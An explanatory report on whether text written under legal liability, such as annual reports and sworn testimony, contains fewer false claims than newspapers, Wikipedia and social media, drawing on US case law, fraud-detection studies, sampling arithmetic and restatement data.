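# Is text written under legal liability more truthful than ordinary text?

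## What legal liability covers and how the accuracy of text is measured

Legal liability for false statements is the risk of a lawsuit, a fine or a prison sentence for saying or writing something untrue or misleading. Executives take on this risk when they sign annual reports, as do witnesses who testify under oath, taxpayers who certify their returns, auditors who vouch for other people's accounts, and lawyers who file court papers. They face legal risks for a false statement that someone posting about the same subject online usually doesn't, so it is natural to suppose that what they write is more truthful than ordinary text. This matters to developers of language models, programs that learn to write by processing enormous collections of text. Developers have to choose which documents to include, and a document whose author risked prison for lying looks like a good candidate.

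*Liability exposure* is the chance that someone sues, fines or prosecutes a writer for a false or misleading statement, together with the size of the penalty. The *claim error rate* is the share of the checkable factual claims in a body of text that are false. The supposition is that more liability exposure lowers the claim error rate. Testing it requires knowing what the law covers, which is less than most people assume, and having a way to count false claims that nobody has reported.

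### Which false statements the law reaches

US law does not forbid falsehood as such. It has a patchwork of prohibitions for particular settings. Under the U.S. Code's *Perjury* chapter (2024), a witness who wilfully states under oath a material matter that the witness does not believe faces up to five years in prison, and so does someone who signs a written declaration under penalty of perjury. A broader statute covers knowing, material falsehoods in dealings with any branch of the federal government, usually with the same five-year maximum. Its text, which the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC) at Syracuse University publishes beside its counts of prosecutions, has a surprising exemption: whatever a party or a party's lawyer submits to a judge in a case. Court briefs look like some of the most exposed writing there is, yet this statute does not touch them. (Judges can discipline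 lawyers under separate rules.)

Securities law covers statements to people who buy and sell shares and bonds. Defamation law lets a person sue over a false statement of fact that damages their reputation, although an American public figure must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. A magazine article that misstates a medieval king's birthday or the melting point of tin gives nobody grounds to sue.

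Even where legal liability applies, much deception is legal. The standard example is *Bronston v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1973. Samuel Bronston owned a film production company that had sought protection from its creditors. At a hearing in 1966, a creditor's lawyer asked him under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. That was also true, but it left out the personal account in Geneva that he had kept for nearly five years and used to move more than $180,000.

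A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and a divided appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that deliberately giving half the truth in place of a proper answer can be a lie. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The justices accepted that Bronston may well have meant to mislead, but held that this made no difference because the perjury statute covers what a witness states without believing it, not what the statement implies. The questioner is responsible for catching an evasive answer, and one more question would have done so. The trial judge had given the jury the example of someone who enters a store 50 times in a day and, when asked how many times, says five. The justices rejected the comparison because "five" does respond to the question, so it is hardly true even in a technical sense. The Justice Department's *Perjury Cases*, a page of its archived manual for prosecutors, concludes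 that jurors should consider whether the witness believed the answer, not whether the witness hoped to mislead.

The Court read another statute the same way in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he disputed his bill, telling a loan servicer for the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, that he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. The statute punishes a "false statement" meant to influence the agency, and the justices held that it does not cover statements that are misleading but not false. They left it to the lower court to decide whether Thompson's words, in context, were actually false. In an example from the oral argument, a surgeon who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" makes a true but misleading statement if 99 of those patients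 died.

Fraud law goes further than perjury law because, as a footnote in *Bronston* explains, a witness answers questions that somebody else has chosen, whereas a swindler selects and arranges his own statements. The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), therefore covers half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because of what the speaker left out. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, even when disclosure rules required the missing information. They must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil with a sulfur content near 3%, and its offering documents did not discuss a coming international rule that would cap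 sulfur in ship fuel at 0.5%. Its share price fell 41% when it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage. The SEC can still bring its own case over a pure omission. Investors can also sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the law required the missing fact in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells new securities to the public.

Liability also depends on *materiality*, the legal and accounting test of whether an error is large enough to affect a reader's decision. Under the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), which is staff guidance and not a formal rule, an error is material if reasonable people would be substantially likely to consider it important. Companies and auditors had been treating anything under 5% as immaterial. The SEC's staff accepted that threshold as a starting point but objected to relying on it alone.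 A 4% overstatement of net income can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, triggers an executive's bonus or conceals something unlawful. The Journal of Accountancy (1999) also noted that, under the bulletin, an intentional misstatement may be illegal even when the item is immaterial. But an accidental 4% error with none of these features may have no legal consequence, even though a fact-checker would mark it false.

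Many fraud laws don't cover honest mistakes because they require *scienter*, the knowledge or recklessness that makes a false statement culpable. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court described scienter as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, and held that investors cannot sue for damages under Rule 10b-5 without alleging it. The SEC must also prove scienter under that rule, but not under two provisions of the 1933 Act, according to LexPlug's brief of *Aaron v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. A buyer suing under Section 11 of that act need not prove any intent to deceive either, according to a 2015 Supreme Court decision quoted in SEC Actions' *Omnicare*. A company may therefore owe large damages for a careless error in a registration statement, even if the same error in a press release would have cost it nothing.

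Opinions mostly escape liability. A sincere opinion in a registration statement does not become an untrue statement of fact because events prove it wrong, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015). The company can be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about its own inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take the opinion to mean. Sales talk ("a world-class team") escapes liability because courts doubt that any sensible buyer relies on it, and some forecasts have had a safe harbor, a statutory shield from liability, since 1995, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

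| Law | Text it covers | State of mind required | Must the error be material? | Can a true but misleading statement count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perjury (18 U.S.C. § 1621) | Sworn testimony, declarations under penalty of perjury | Wilful; the witness does not believe the statement | Yes | No |
| False statements to the government (§ 1001) | Statements and documents in federal matters, except parties' submissions to a judge | Knowing and wilful | Yes | If it conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme |
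| False statements about loans (§ 1014) | Statements meant to influence the deposit insurer, among others | Knowing | No | No |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Statements connected with trading in securities | Scienter | Yes | Yes, though silence alone cannot |
| Section 11 | Registration statements | No intent to deceive needed | Yes | Yes, and so can the omission of a required fact |

The legal risk attached to text "written under liability" varies widely between documents, and even between sentences on the same page. For example, an audited sales figure may appear next to a cheerful remark about the company's culture, which carries less risk.

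### Three ways liability can change a text

Suppose a legislature doubles the penalty for false statements in some type of document, and the claim error rate of those documents falls. The obvious explanation is that the higher penalty deterred some people from lying.

Another possibility is that the writers said less. They may have cut risky claims, or hedged them until nobody could call them false ("sales may be affected by a range of factors"). This can lower the error rate without adding any true statements. Suppose a document has 100 checkable claims, 5 of them false, and lawyers strike out 20 claims, 4 of them false. The error rate drops from 5% to 1.25%, but readers lose 16 true statements. People have long worried that liability would discourage people from giving information. In *Bronston*, the justices cited a historical study which found that, when perjury first became a common-law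 offense, the most important policy consideration was that punishment not be so harsh that witnesses stayed away.

The writers may also have paid for more checking. A company that fears a lawsuit hires auditors, keeps better records, and has lawyers review the draft, then corrects the errors they find. The law can also encourage correction directly. Under one U.S. federal statute, a witness who admits to a false declaration during the same court proceeding can escape prosecution if the admission comes early enough. Checking catches mistakes that the writer didn't know about, which deterrence cannot do. But organizations can also pay for checking without any legal threat, as magazines with fact-checking departments do. The important kind is *verification*, which means checking a statement against evidence that its writer does not control. If audited accounts turn out to be accurate, the audit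 may be the main reason, with the threat of punishment contributing very little. In that case, unverified text with high legal exposure and verified text with low exposure would deserve quite different amounts of trust.

### When a lie pays

The deterrent part has a simple model behind it. A person will lie when

gain > (probability of being caught × penalty) + personal cost of lying

where the personal cost is whatever the person would pay to avoid the guilt or discomfort of it. Say a manager stands to gain a $200,000 bonus from a false sales figure. The chance of being caught is 10%, the penalty would be $1.5 million, and the manager's conscience is worth $30,000. The right-hand side comes to $150,000 + $30,000 = $180,000, so the lie pays. Raise the chance of being caught to 15% and the right-hand side becomes $255,000, and the manager reports the true figure. A penalty of $2.25 million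 at the old 10% would have had exactly the same effect.

In the model, then, detection and punishment are interchangeable, though this assumes that the manager weighs a small chance of ruin by its average loss, which real people may not do. They have looked less interchangeable in court. *Bronston* quotes Montesquieu comparing France, where perjury was a capital crime but the accused could not call witnesses, with England, where perjurers faced the relatively mild pillory but the court heard witnesses from both sides. Montesquieu thought false testimony was less dangerous in England because the accused could answer it.

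"Caught" has to mean caught and punished, so the gaps in the law matter here too. The chance of a lawful perjury conviction for an answer like Bronston's is zero, whatever the maximum sentence. Only conscience is left to restrain the speaker, and a misleading truth probably troubles most people less than a flat lie. The inequality doesn't apply to honest mistakes, since nobody weighs the gain from an error they don't know they are making.

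Prosecutions for perjury are also very rare. TRAC counted 2 federal prosecutions and 8 convictions under the general perjury statute in the first eight months of fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. From October through March, it counted 2 prosecutions under the separate statute on false declarations in court and 218 under the broader law on false statements to the government. These counts don't show how likely a lying witness is to be caught, because nobody knows how many witnesses lied. Perjury prosecutions could be rare because most witnesses are honest or because those who lie are seldom caught.

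### Recorded errors and true errors

The same ambiguity affects every measure built on errors that somebody happened to find. The *detection rate* is the share of existing false statements that anyone ever finds and records. Leaving aside false accusations,

recorded error rate = true error rate × detection rate

If 2% of the claims in a set of company filings are false, and auditors, regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers find half of those, the recorded error rate is 1%. If 10% of the claims in a set of investment blogs are false, and readers find one in twenty of those, the recorded rate is 0.5%. The filings then have twice the blogs' recorded error rate, even though false claims are five times as common in the blogs. For the same reason, a reform that adds inspectors can raise the recorded error rate of a body of text in the year its accuracy starts to improve.

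In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) rearrange this relation to calculate the true amount of fraud, dividing the fraud that came to light by the chance of fraud coming to light. That chance is hard to estimate without a group of companies in which nearly all fraud has surfaced, so they used the clients of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed. Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001, as well as about a fifth of all large listed US companies. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to be suspicious, while reporters and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) looked for another scandal like Enron's.

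Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001, so the new scrutiny could not have deterred them. They also compared Andersen's clients with other companies on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, and found the clients no more likely to have been committing fraud. Yet more fraud came to light among the clients afterwards. If the two groups had the same true rate of fraud, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, then the ordinary detection rate is the exposed rate at other companies divided by the exposed rate at those clients. Their best estimate is about one third. If some fraud stayed hidden even under scrutiny, the ordinary detection rate was lower.

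Anyone who ranked companies by exposed fraud in those years would have wrongly concluded that Andersen's former clients were the less truthful group. Legal records have another weakness as a measure of truth. As Dyck and colleagues point out, an act counts as fraud only if it involves misrepresentation, materiality and intent, and intent can only be proved in court. The cases they use settled before a verdict, so such a database records alleged fraud, and some of the allegations may be wrong.

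### Counting claims

A researcher can avoid most of this by drawing a random sample of text and checking it from scratch, whether or not anyone has complained about it. The unit is the single checkable claim. Whole documents are a poor unit because a long one will nearly always contain some error and a short one often won't. Sentences are also a poor unit because one sentence can mix claims that can be checked with claims that can't. For example, "Founded in 1987, the firm is Poland's largest maker of brake pads and expects another excellent year" contains a date, a ranking that someone can check after deciding what "largest" means, and an expectation that no one can check when it appears.

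The checker lists the claims, sets aside those that nobody could test, and compares each of the rest with evidence that the writer does not control. Comparing a company's report with the company's own website mostly tests consistency. Still, a checker who finds two incompatible figures for the same quantity can record at least one error without knowing which figure is wrong. Similarly, under the U.S. Code, prosecutors who hold two irreconcilable sworn declarations by the same person need not specify which one is false.

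Checkers also miss some errors. This does less harm to the comparison if the same people check both bodies of text, with the same effort and without knowing which is which. If they find 70% of the errors in each, both measured error rates are too low by the same proportion, and the ratio between them is unchanged.

The claim error rate does not count statements that are true but misleading. Bronston's answers about Swiss bank accounts contained no false claims, so his rate was zero. A study of misleading text needs a separate tally, in which judges write down what an ordinary reader would conclude from a passage and then check whether that conclusion is true. Reporting the number of checkable claims per thousand words also helps, because a fall in both that number and the error rate suggests that writers are avoiding checkable claims.

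### Comparing like with like

Comparing all annual reports with all blogs, for example, would not isolate the effect of liability even if every claim were checked perfectly, because the two genres make different sorts of claims. Suppose that writers everywhere get 1% of easy claims wrong (addresses, dates, the number of shares outstanding) and 10% of hard ones (causes, market trends, a rival's plans). If 90% of the claims in filings are easy, the error rate for filings is 1.9%. If only 30% of the claims in blogs are easy, the error rate for blogs is 7.3%, nearly four times as high, even though liability has no effect in this example. Differences in the writers' education, spending on editing and the age of the documents can produce similar gaps.

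A *matched comparison* removes much of this by comparing statements on the same subject, or by the same speaker, that differ in liability exposure. A researcher can compare how a company describes a product recall in its annual report and in an advertisement, or follow one kind of document before and after a court or legislature changed the rules. However, annual reports and advertisements also have different readers, and a change in the law often brings new inspectors along with new penalties, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the penalties from that of the inspections. The most informative cases are those in which only the penalties or only the inspections changed.

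### How many claims to check

False claims are a small minority in most careful writing, and telling two small percentages apart takes a lot of checking. Suppose the true claim error rates are 2% in one body of text and 5% in another. A researcher wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference (the significance level) and notices this difference 80% of the time (the power). For equal groups the number of claims needed in each is roughly

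n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05 this is 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more exact version gives 588, so about 590 checked claims per group, and nearly 1,200 in all. In those samples the researcher would expect around 12 false claims from the better text and 30 from the worse.

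The closer two error rates are, the more claims must be checked to tell them apart. Distinguishing 2% from 5% takes about 590 claims per group, but distinguishing 2% from 3% takes about 3,800. The number also rises if checkers miss errors. If they catch only half, the measured rates fall from 2% and 5% to 1% and 2.5%, and the number of claims needed per group rises from 590 to about 1,200.

These calculations assume that the claims are independent. They rarely are, because errors cluster in documents by careless or dishonest authors. A standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims taken from each document and ρ measures how alike the claims within a document are. With 20 claims per document and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9, so each group needs about 1,700 claims from 86 documents instead of 590 claims. For the same total number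 of claims, taking a few from each of many documents therefore gives a much more precise estimate than taking hundreds from each of a few.

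## Error rates in newspapers, Wikipedia and social media

Few studies of ordinary text come close to that design. Most count the articles or posts that contain an error rather than the false claims themselves, and some let people with a stake in the text decide what is an error. They still give a rough idea of how accurate people are when they write with little legal risk, which is the baseline for comparison with filings and testimony.

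### Newspapers

Error rates have been measured longest for American newspapers. In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota mailed 1,000 news items from three Minneapolis dailies to people named in them and asked what was wrong. Of the 591 items in the results, 46% had at least one error. Scott Maier ran the largest survey of this kind, sending 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers to people the reporters had used as sources. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that the 3,287 who replied found a factual error in 48% of the stories. A figure of 61% also circulates, but it includes "subjective" errors such as omissions and misplaced emphasis. It comes from a table in Maier's 2005 paper that Jonathan Stray reproduces in a post on measuring news accuracy.

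Most of the factual errors were small, and the sources rated them 2.8 on average on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The most common errors were misquotations (21% of stories), inaccurate headlines (15%) and wrong numbers (13%).

People quoted in a story are not neutral judges of it. For *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) asked reporters about the errors their sources had alleged. The reporters disputed most of them, and Tillinghast concluded that many were differences of opinion. But sources also miss errors in the parts of a story they know nothing about. Researchers in Ireland avoided both problems by checking 54 newspaper items themselves. They found errors in 29 (54%), as Porlezza and colleagues note, so the surveys of sources are probably roughly accurate.

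Newspapers corrected very few of these errors. In a follow-up study by Maier, described by the online magazine Slate, about 69% of 3,600 sources replied and reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The papers ran corrections for 23 of those stories. As with fraud, counting only the detected cases would understate the rate. Published corrections would suggest that about 1% of the stories were faulty, while sources reported errors in 49%.

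### Does defamation law make newspapers more accurate?

Newspapers can be sued for defamation, so they are not a liability-free comparison. An editor who fears a suit may check an accusation more carefully, or may only soften or drop it. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court worried that critics of public officials would hold back even true statements if they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the cost of trying. The Court therefore required officials who sue for defamation to prove that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

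That decision greatly reduced American newspapers' liability for what they print about officials. If the old liability had been keeping ordinary errors out of the paper, the error rate should have risen afterwards. The rate of factual errors was similar before and after, at 46% of stories in 1936 and 48% in Maier's survey. The total error rate did rise, from 41% in a 1965 study to 54% in 1967 and 60% in 1968, but the 1967 study was the first to separate factual from subjective errors, and the later totals include both.

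A comparison between countries also found no sign that stricter defamation law makes newspapers more accurate. Porlezza and colleagues repeated Maier's survey in Switzerland and Italy, where defamation is a crime and officials who sue don't have to meet the *Sullivan* standard. Sources found factual errors in 60% of 504 Swiss stories and 52% of 154 Italian ones, both higher than the American rate. This evidence is weak because only 15% of the Italian sources replied, Swiss sources may be stricter, and American stories traditionally went through at least two full-time editors while European reporters tended to review each other's work.

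A more basic reason not to expect much effect is that defamation law doesn't cover most newspaper errors. If a paper says an 81-year-old woman is 82, she has no case, and nobody has a case over poor coverage of the federal budget. The accuracy of budget coverage varies a great deal between papers that operate under much the same law. MediaWell's *Just How Accurate Are American News Media* scored newspapers on how closely their coverage of defense, welfare and health budgets followed actual spending. The Houston Chronicle did very well and the Minneapolis Star-Tribune did badly.

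The surveys contain one hint that legal liability makes newspapers more accurate. American sources found wrong names in only 3.4% of stories, and a wrong name can turn an ordinary crime report into a libel of an innocent person. The low rate could come from careful checking of legally risky details, but names are also easier to get right than quotations.

Sources thought that 10.6% of American stories understated matters, against 4.7% of Swiss ones. If stricter law made newspapers timid, the Swiss figure should be the higher one. However, these surveys sample only published stories, so they can't detect the most serious kind of caution, which is when a lawyer persuades an editor to drop a story. A researcher would need the drafts as well. I would conclude only that defamation law seems to do little about everyday mistakes. Surveys of such mistakes can't settle how the law affects damaging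 accusations, which are its actual target.

### Encyclopedias

An encyclopedia entry on a scientific subject carries almost no legal risk, so its accuracy depends on things other than liability. *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Nature, 2005) compared Wikipedia, which volunteers write, with Encyclopaedia Britannica, which had paid editors. Nature's news staff sent experts 50 pairs of entries without telling them which encyclopedia each entry came from. The 42 usable reviews listed 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia, about four per entry, and 123 in Britannica, about three per entry. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. The pair of entries on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev accounted for 11 of the 39 additional errors in Wikipedia.

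When Britannica demanded a retraction, Nature (2006) acknowledged that its staff had not checked the experts' criticisms, some of which might be wrong. But the experts had judged the entries blind, so their mistakes should not have favored either encyclopedia, and Britannica had contested fewer than half of the points. Legal liability is unlikely to explain whatever advantage Britannica had.

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025), Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and used a language-model system called CLAIRE to search the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicted them. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and human reviewers confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. The true share of contradicted facts is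 probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

In a typical contradiction from the team's larger collection, the article on Oscar Niemeyer gave the Brazilian architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34. More than half of the contradictions in the collection involved numbers, and many of those were off by one. Semnani and colleagues also give figures by subject, from 5.6% in mathematics to 17.7% in history. These seem to count flagged facts that nobody had confirmed, so they shouldn't be read as error rates.

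A contradiction doesn't always mean that the fact in the sample is wrong, because the error may be in the other passage. And if Wikipedia gives a false date only once, no other passage contradicts it.

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) tested whether Wikipedia's citations support what it says. They used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare claims in 1,485 biographies with the cited sources that anyone can read online. The sources failed to support 26.5% of the claims, eight times the rate of contradictions. An unsupported claim may well be true, because the evidence may be in a printed book, for example, or in a citation attached to a neighboring sentence. Readers who check the online sources will therefore fail to verify many claims that are true.

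### Social media and health claims

The largest recent measurement of misinformation on social media is *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), by a group of European fact-checkers and researchers led by Science Feedback. They collected about 3.3 million posts from October 2025 in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, then drew 500 per platform in each country, giving widely viewed posts a proportionally greater chance of selection. Professional fact-checkers looked for posts that stated or clearly implied a verifiably false or misleading claim that might cause public harm. Such posts made up 25% of the relevant posts on TikTok, 15% on Facebook, 12% on YouTube, 11% on X, 8% on Instagram and 1% on LinkedIn.

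The team measured these error rates on subjects with a high risk of misinformation, such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, so they don't apply to social media as a whole. Half of the search terms were also either ambiguous or typical of misleading posts ("climate scam"). *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the project's previous round and found that the choice of search terms could add more uncertainty than the random sampling did. The published margins, 22.6% to 27.5% for TikTok, leave this out and are therefore too narrow.

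The gap between TikTok and LinkedIn is large, even though users of both face much the same law. Some of it may be an artifact of sampling, since only LinkedIn supplied the random sample the researchers had asked for. But people on LinkedIn also write in front of their employers and colleagues, and fear of embarrassment may restrain them where the law does not, though the study didn't test this.

Health accounted for 43% of the false or misleading posts. Studies of health content alone often report much higher rates, but from samples likely to produce them. *Quality of Cancer-Related Information on New Media (2014-2023)*, a systematic review from 2025, describes one study in which all ten of the most-viewed YouTube videos on cannabis oil and skin cancer contained misinformation, and another that found it in 76% of videos on prostate cancer. Most of the studies in the review used no standard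 tool for judging accuracy. Ten videos about a dubious cure are also weak evidence of how accurate health advice is in general.

Some widely quoted figures measure what people report seeing, not the text itself. *Exposure to health misinformation on social media across key health domains* (Çeleğen and Sarıöz, 2026) combined surveys that asked people whether they had come across health misinformation. The answers depend on how many false claims there are, but also on how much people read and how well they recognize a false claim.

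### From articles and posts to claims

About half of newspaper stories contain an error, but the error rate per claim is much lower because each story makes many claims. The figures in Maier's follow-up study imply about 1.05 factual errors per story. Nobody counted the claims in those stories, so the rate per claim depends on an assumed number. When Semnani and colleagues had a language model split short Wikipedia passages into single facts, it produced about nine per passage. At that density, a 400-word news story would contain roughly 100 facts. A human checker who ignored trivial facts might list 40. These two counts give an error rate of between 1% and 2.6% per claim.

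The errors were also concentrated in some stories. If they had fallen at random, about 65% of stories would have had at least one, but only 49% did.

The published percentages for social media are shares of posts, including opinion posts that nobody could check. Excluding those, using Science Feedback's shares for each category, raises TikTok's figure from 25% to about 44% of the remaining posts, and LinkedIn's from 1% to about 1.6%.

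| Text | Measured result | Assumption | Implied claim error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US newspaper stories | 1.05 factual errors per story | 40 to 100 checkable claims per story | 1% to 2.6% |
| English Wikipedia | 3.3% of facts contradicted elsewhere in Wikipedia | The sampled fact is the wrong one between half the time and always | 1.6% to 3.3%, plus errors that nothing contradicts |
| TikTok posts on high-risk subjects | About 44% of checkable posts | Five claims per post, one of them false in each misleading post | About 9% |
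| LinkedIn posts on the same subjects | About 1.6% of checkable posts | The same | About 0.3% |

The rows are too different to rank. Newspaper sources counted misspellings as errors, while the social media checkers ignored any falsehood that seemed harmless. Nature didn't publish how many claims its encyclopedia entries contained, so its results can't be converted to a rate per claim. Still, the figures suggest that a few claims in a hundred are wrong in ordinary edited text, rather than half, so liability has much less room to improve accuracy than the headline figures imply.

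### Why fact-checkers' verdicts are not error rates

Fact-checking organizations publish thousands of verdicts, but the share rated "false" can't be used as an error rate because fact-checkers don't pick claims at random. *Fact-checking what matters*, a 2026 commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, sets out a method for choosing claims by the harm they are likely to do, which is a sensible way to use limited time. Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have been trying out the method since 2024.

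Suppose a politician makes 1,000 checkable claims, of which 50 are false. Fact-checkers examine 60% of the false claims, because these sound suspicious, and 2% of the true ones. They publish 30 verdicts of "false" and 19 of "true". About 61% of the published verdicts are therefore "false", although only 5% of the politician's checkable claims are false.

Fact-checkers' verdicts are probably reliable, but the claims they choose to check may not be representative. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) examined 22,349 articles by the American organizations Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had checked. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the rating scales, only one pair of verdicts conflicted, though the two organizations mostly checked different claims. Fact-checkers overlap more when they follow the same person. *Cross-checking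 journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found that the Washington Post had also checked 77% of the statements by Donald Trump that PolitiFact checked, but both may have been drawn to the same doubtful statements.

### Filings and web text under one method

No study has turned up in which the same people checked random samples of claims from company filings and from ordinary web text in the same way, which would be the most direct comparison for judging the effect of liability. The nearest is *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), which describes software for testing what companies said when they first offered shares to the public. For each claim, the software searches SEC filings for relevant passages and can add text from up to three web pages outside the SEC's site. It then keeps the six or eight most relevant passages as evidence.

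This design uses web pages to help judge the companies' claims but doesn't test the accuracy of the pages themselves. When web search is off, all the evidence comes from filings, many of which the company wrote, so the test is closer to a consistency check than to verification.

The same approach could test claims about the same companies in the trade press or on investment blogs, provided the evidence came from somewhere else. If 2% of claims in the press and 1% of those in filings were false, the formula for sample size gives about 2,300 claims from each to detect the difference, and more after accounting for clustering.

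## Restatements, enforcement and undetected fraud in company annual reports

Without that comparison, anyone judging the accuracy of company filings has to rely on the errors that companies, auditors, regulators and investors have caught. The longest record of such errors is for annual reports, which most US companies with publicly traded shares must file with the SEC on Form 10-K.

### Who answers for an annual report

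The chief executive, the finance chief, the top accounting officer and a majority of the directors sign the annual report. If it contains a material falsehood, the SEC can bring a case against the company and the people responsible. Investors can also sue over the falsehood under Rule 10b-5 if they can show scienter. They can sue under Section 11 without proving intent if the company makes the report part of a registration statement for new securities, as many large companies do. In that case, the auditor is also liable for the accounts it approved.

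The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress's response to Enron and similar scandals, also requires the chief executive and the finance chief to certify each report personally. In one certificate, each officer states that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's condition. The officers also take responsibility for internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and theft. A second, shorter certificate carries criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly certifies a report that does not meet the legal requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the violation was willful.

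The phrase about the officer's knowledge gives a defense to executives who honestly didn't know about a fraud, but others can also claim ignorance. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the new law, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

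Auditors check much less than the officers certify. They audit the financial statements and notes, and at larger companies they also give an opinion on the internal controls. They ask banks to confirm balances, watch staff count inventory, and trace a sample of sales to contracts and payments. These checks can verify the accounts because they use evidence the company doesn't control, such as the bank's answer. They work less well for estimates, such as future losses on loans, which depend on managers' assumptions. Auditors don't audit the rest of the report, but they read it for conflicts with the accounts. It includes the description of the business, the managers' discussion of the year and the list of risks.

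Liability therefore covers the whole report, but auditors verify only part of it. Annual reports could help separate the effects of liability and verification if someone counted the false claims in the audited and unaudited parts and allowed for the difference between figures and prose. The audits may soon change. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, reports that the SEC plans to ease some of the audit rules that followed Enron, which could cost US accounting firms more than $400 million in fees.

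### How often companies correct their accounts

A *restatement* is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. In a "Big R" restatement, the company announces that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts and issues corrected ones. In a "little r" restatement, the company revises the old figures in a later report because the error was immaterial at the time but would make the current accounts materially wrong if left uncorrected. *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States*, a study by the Center for Audit Quality, an auditing industry body, found 5,793 restatements from 2013 to 2022. Of these, 1,352 (23%) were Big R, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown.

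About 3% of companies a year announced a Big R restatement from 2005 to 2024, according to *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025), a staff note from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee auditors. Of the companies that announced one, 29% had changed auditors in the previous year, compared with 11% of all companies in a typical year. These figures imply that roughly 8% of companies with a new auditor announce a Big R restatement, against 2.4% of the rest.

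New auditors may be finding errors that their predecessors missed or tolerated. But auditors also resign when they distrust a client's accounts, so companies with new auditors probably had more errors before the change.

The total number of restatements fell from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022, which the Journal of Accountancy's *Financial restatements drop, a good sign for reporting quality* took as encouraging. It also fell from 477 in 2024 to 391 in 2025, the second-lowest count in 20 years, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*, which uses the Audit Analytics database. Accounts may well have improved. However, the number of companies filing with the SEC has also declined, according to Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements*, and that alone would lower the count.

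Executives also have some influence over whether an error leads to a restatement, because the company first judges whether the error is material. Stock exchange rules introduced in 2023 required companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on figures later restated. This gives executives a reason to get the accounts right, but also to argue that an error is too small to restate.

Many of the corrections concern how to apply accounting rules. Ideagen found that the most common issue in 2025 was the treatment of debt and equity, including whether something a company had issued counted as debt or equity. This issue appeared in 27% of restatements. Revenue recognition, which includes deciding which period a sale belongs in, came second at 14%. In such cases the transaction usually took place, but the company recorded it under the wrong heading or in the wrong year.

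### The blank-check surge of 2021

The number of restatements rose by 289% in 2021, according to Audit Analytics' *2021 Financial Restatements* (2022). The law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2022) reported that about 12.7% of companies announced one that year, close to the record of 13.6% in 2006. These totals alone do not show that American accounts had become much less reliable.

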